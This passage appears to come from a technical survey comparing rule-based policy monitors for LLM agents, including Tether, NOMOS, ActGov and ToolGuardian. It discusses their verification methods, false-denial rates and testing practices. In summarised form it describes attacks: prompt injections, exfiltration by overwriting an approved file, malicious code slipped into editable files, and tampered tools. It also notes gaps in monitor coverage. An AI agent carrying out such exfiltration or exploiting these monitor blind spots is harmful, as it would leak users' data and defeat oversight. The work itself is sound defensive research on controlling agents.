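Some systems try to prove that a policy is right before anyone uses it. Yu and colleagues describe VeriGuard, which generates policy code in Python. A verifier tries to prove that each piece meets a contract, a formal statement of what must hold before and after the code runs. If the proof fails, the verifier returns a counterexample and the system rewrites the code. The proof only shows that the code meets the contract, so it can't detect a contract that misstates the policy. While the agent runs, a language model also has to match the agent's data to the code's inputs. VeriGuard has no public code and was tested on other benchmarks, so its results can't be compared directly with those of NOMOS.

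*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to draft rules from tool specifications, harmless runs and observed failures. After each change, the Z3 solver searches for a case in which the rules would give a verdict that violates a safety requirement. If it finds one, the rules are revised again; otherwise, an administrator reviews them. The solver can cover every case because the rules depend on a fixed list of facts, each with a limited number of values, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source. But a language model determines some of these values from text, and a wrong value can still lead to a wrong verdict. The paper reports fewer successful prompt injections on two benchmarks, with task completion preserved.

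Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues proved that seven statements about their 24 rules hold for runs of any length. One is that data marked secret never enters the agent's context if none was there at the start. Another is that an agent can't gain administrator rights once it has read untrusted or sensitive data. In tests, Tether stopped all 344 attacks within its scope. Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, stopped 91.6% of them and blocked 9.7% of harmless runs. Given Tether's rules as text, it stopped 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of harmless runs.

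The scope left out a lot, including runs with background processes or databases, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. Sistla and colleagues also judge that 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other can be assessed only by reading their content, for example when an agent puts malicious code into a file it is allowed to edit.

None of the seven proofs limits false denials, since a policy that denied every action would satisfy all of them. Instead, the developers had a language model repeatedly revise the rules, using benchmark runs, until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. The 4.7% rate therefore partly reflects how well the rules fit those benchmarks. CodeQL refinements that worked on alerts their developers had read removed far fewer of the alerts they hadn't read, and Tether's rules may also do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

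### Other rule languages

Recursive Datalog makes it easy to follow influence through a run but hard to analyse a policy in advance. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of recursive policies, whether they always give the same verdicts. Cedar, Amazon's language for access rules, omits recursion so that tools can answer such questions. Before a change goes live, an analyser can check whether the new policy allows anything the old one denied. Yu and colleagues mention a project in which a language model translates agent instructions into Cedar, and the analyser reports rules that have no effect or conflict with others.

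Cedar's drawback is that it evaluates each request separately. Sistla and colleagues give an example in which an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory over it and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but a monitor should allow only the first. Tether labels each file and updates the labels after every action. The copy marks the report as sensitive, and a simple rule then denies the second upload. The labels track taint one event at a time, in place of recursive rules. A team could combine the approaches by using a small program to track taint and pass the result to Cedar as another attribute. This would separate the few recursive rules from the hundreds of ordinary ones, which Cedar's tools could analyse.

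Invariant Guardrails matches patterns in the record of a run, such as an email that comes after a web page. In Datalog, that pattern is:

```
Deny(b) :- ReadsWebPage(a), SendsEmail(b), Before(a, b).
```

The rule is short and easy to read. For a single agent, it gives much the same verdicts as FORGE's taint rules, because FORGE assumes that everything in an agent's history influences its next message. With several agents in one record, it blocks too much. In the example with the vendor's document, agent B's email came after agent A had read the document, so the rule would block it even though agent B had seen only the date.

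In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, some conditions and a response. The trigger names the kind of event the rule applies to, so a rule about payments doesn't run when the agent reads a file, and fewer checks can go wrong. AgentSpec's developers also had a language model write rules for embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. According to Yu and colleagues, these rules had a precision of about 96% but a recall of 71%, so they missed 29% of the cases they should have caught.

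*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses answer set programming, a relative of Datalog that also accepts rules whose negations form a loop. For the circular rules about being underage or an adult, answer set programming gives two possible answers, one in which the person is underage and one in which they are an adult. Multiple answers are useful for puzzles and planning, but a policy needs a single verdict, so its author has to make sure that only one answer exists. On 20 scenarios in which a tool call was either allowed or not, ToolGuardian's answer-set rules, a version in ordinary code and a language model all gave the right verdict every time, so these results give no reason to prefer one of the three.

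### Testing on recorded runs

For an agent policy, the equivalent of a CodeQL test is a recorded run and the verdicts the policy should give. If the rules don't call a language model, replaying a run takes very little compute and always gives the same verdicts.

NOMOS replays its rules over runs that the agent completed successfully without a monitor, and counts how many of the agent's calls the rules would have refused. This exposed a serious error in rules for a phone company. Under the company's policy document, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule against sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check, but in the replay it refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition correctly prevented the agent from reactivating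 a phone line while a bill was overdue, and it refused none of 44 reactivation calls. Yu and colleagues conclude that a repair should apply to one combination of rule and tool, because deleting the whole rule would also have removed the correct restriction.

Replaying recorded runs gives little evidence about rules that never refuse a call. In the retail policy, 12 of the 24 active combinations of rule and tool never refused a call in 456 recorded runs, so the recordings don't show whether they would block the right calls. A maintainer could track this as rule coverage, the share of rules that the tests exercise. A mutation test goes further by breaking a rule, for example by deleting one condition, and checking whether any test fails. If all the tests still pass, they don't cover that condition. Ravindran and Deochake similarly removed whole groups of rules from ToolGuardian. Its results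 on the 20 scenarios became much worse, so the scenarios do test those groups.

Tests can also contain the same mistake as the rule they check. The airline's document forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows customers to upgrade the cabin. NOMOS's rule blocked the upgrades too. The hand-written rules that served as a reference contained the same error, so they gave the same result for all 228 refusals in the airline replay. The false denials were found only when a language model reviewed refusals with access to the full document. But in a separate audit, 30 of that model's 77 disagreements with the hand-written rules were its own errors about facts in the record.

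NOMOS's developers kept the faulty payment rule in the compiler's regression tests, so any later version of the compiler that doesn't flag it fails the test. Beyond that, the papers on FORGE, NOMOS and Tether don't describe a permanent set of recorded runs with agreed verdicts that every policy change has to pass.

### Reporting before blocking

Like GitHub's experimental queries, new policy rules can go through a trial stage. The policy needs only a table of the rules that are in force:

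```
Deny(a)         :- Matches(rule, a), Enforced(rule).
Report(rule, a) :- Matches(rule, a), !Enforced(rule).
```

A new rule then only reports the calls it would have denied. To put it into force, a maintainer adds one row.

A rule as bad as the one about payment requests would show up within a few runs. Approving a whole policy also takes few runs. If 59 typical harmless runs in a row produce no report, the maintainer can be 95% confident that the policy would disrupt fewer than 5% of such runs. Approving a single rule takes far more. In the example with 200 rules, each rule can be allowed to disrupt only about one harmless run in 3,900, and confirming that with the same confidence would take nearly 12,000 runs without a report. A report-only phase can therefore expose bad rules quickly, but it can't distinguish very good rules from slightly too strict ones.

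None of the FORGE, NOMOS and Tether papers describes a trial in which new rules only report on live traffic. NOMOS's replay comes closest. In a replay, the recorded run continues after a call that the rules would have refused, so it can't show whether the agent would have recovered. Live reports would have the same weakness. In NOMOS's airline replay, the rules refused five of the six bookings made in successful runs, mostly because the agent had treated one confirmation as covering several changes. But when the developers enforced the rules, the agent completed more tasks than before.

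The reports would also supply the data for precision grades. If people judged a sample of each rule's denials, a maintainer could publish the share that was correct, and other teams could use it to decide which rules to trust. Yu and colleagues publish refusal rates from their own replays, but none of the three systems grades its rules for users the way CodeQL does.

### Enforcing some rules and asking about others

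For some of the actions a monitor wrongly denies, it would be better to ask the user. Of Tether's 74 false denials, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't called for, as when a package installation edited the list of user accounts. Another seven involved connections to undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues suggest that the monitor could ask the user in such cases. This would reduce outright false denials from 4.7% of harmless runs to 1.1%, but users would have to answer the questions and might start approving everything if there were too many.

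The other 17 came from commands such as a text search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent never uses their contents. Tether treats the agent as having read those files and blocks its later actions. The same surplus influence makes FORGE's flow policy so strict.

A rule may never be fit to enforce on some agents. NOMOS denies actions whose target the user didn't name. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where users usually name the person to pay, this lowered the share of harmless tasks completed from 79.2% to 70.8%. In the Slack tasks, the share fell from 90.5% to 14.3%, because the agent often has to write to a channel or open a link that it found in a message, which the attacks also try to make it do. A trial in report-only mode would have shown this without interrupting anyone's work.

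### Repairing rules when tools change

NOMOS repeats most of its static checks whenever it loads a set of rules. These checks caught a rule from the larger commercial model that would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the customer was authenticated. NOMOS dropped the rule because none of the tools could authenticate a customer.

The same behaviour could be dangerous after a developer renames a tool. Suppose they rename both of the retailer's authentication tools but forget to update NOMOS's table of which tools satisfy which conditions. The rule that requires authentication would then look impossible to satisfy, so NOMOS would drop it, and the agent could look up orders for anyone. A maintainer should therefore treat a dropped rule as an error that prevents the policy from going live, much as a CodeQL query stops compiling when it refers to a deleted class.

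A tool can also change what it does without changing its name. Ravindran and Deochake built malicious versions of eight real open-source tools that kept the original descriptions and normal functions. ToolGuardian examines a tool's description, its system calls and its effects in a simulated run, and answer-set rules then decide whether to admit it. On the eight malicious tools and eight harmless ones, it was right 88% of the time, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.86. If every verdict was simply to admit or reject, those scores mean it caught six of the malicious tools and wrongly rejected none. Adding an analysis of the source code revealed more dangerous behaviour but also led to the rejection of more harmless tools with wide powers. A team could repeat this examination whenever a supplier updates a tool.

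Repairs can cause false denials too. On the Slack tasks, the check for mismatched arguments found rules that could never apply, and NOMOS replaced their condition with the broader one. Successful attacks fell from 15 in 105 runs to none, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Testing the repair only on attacks would have missed the drop in completed tasks.
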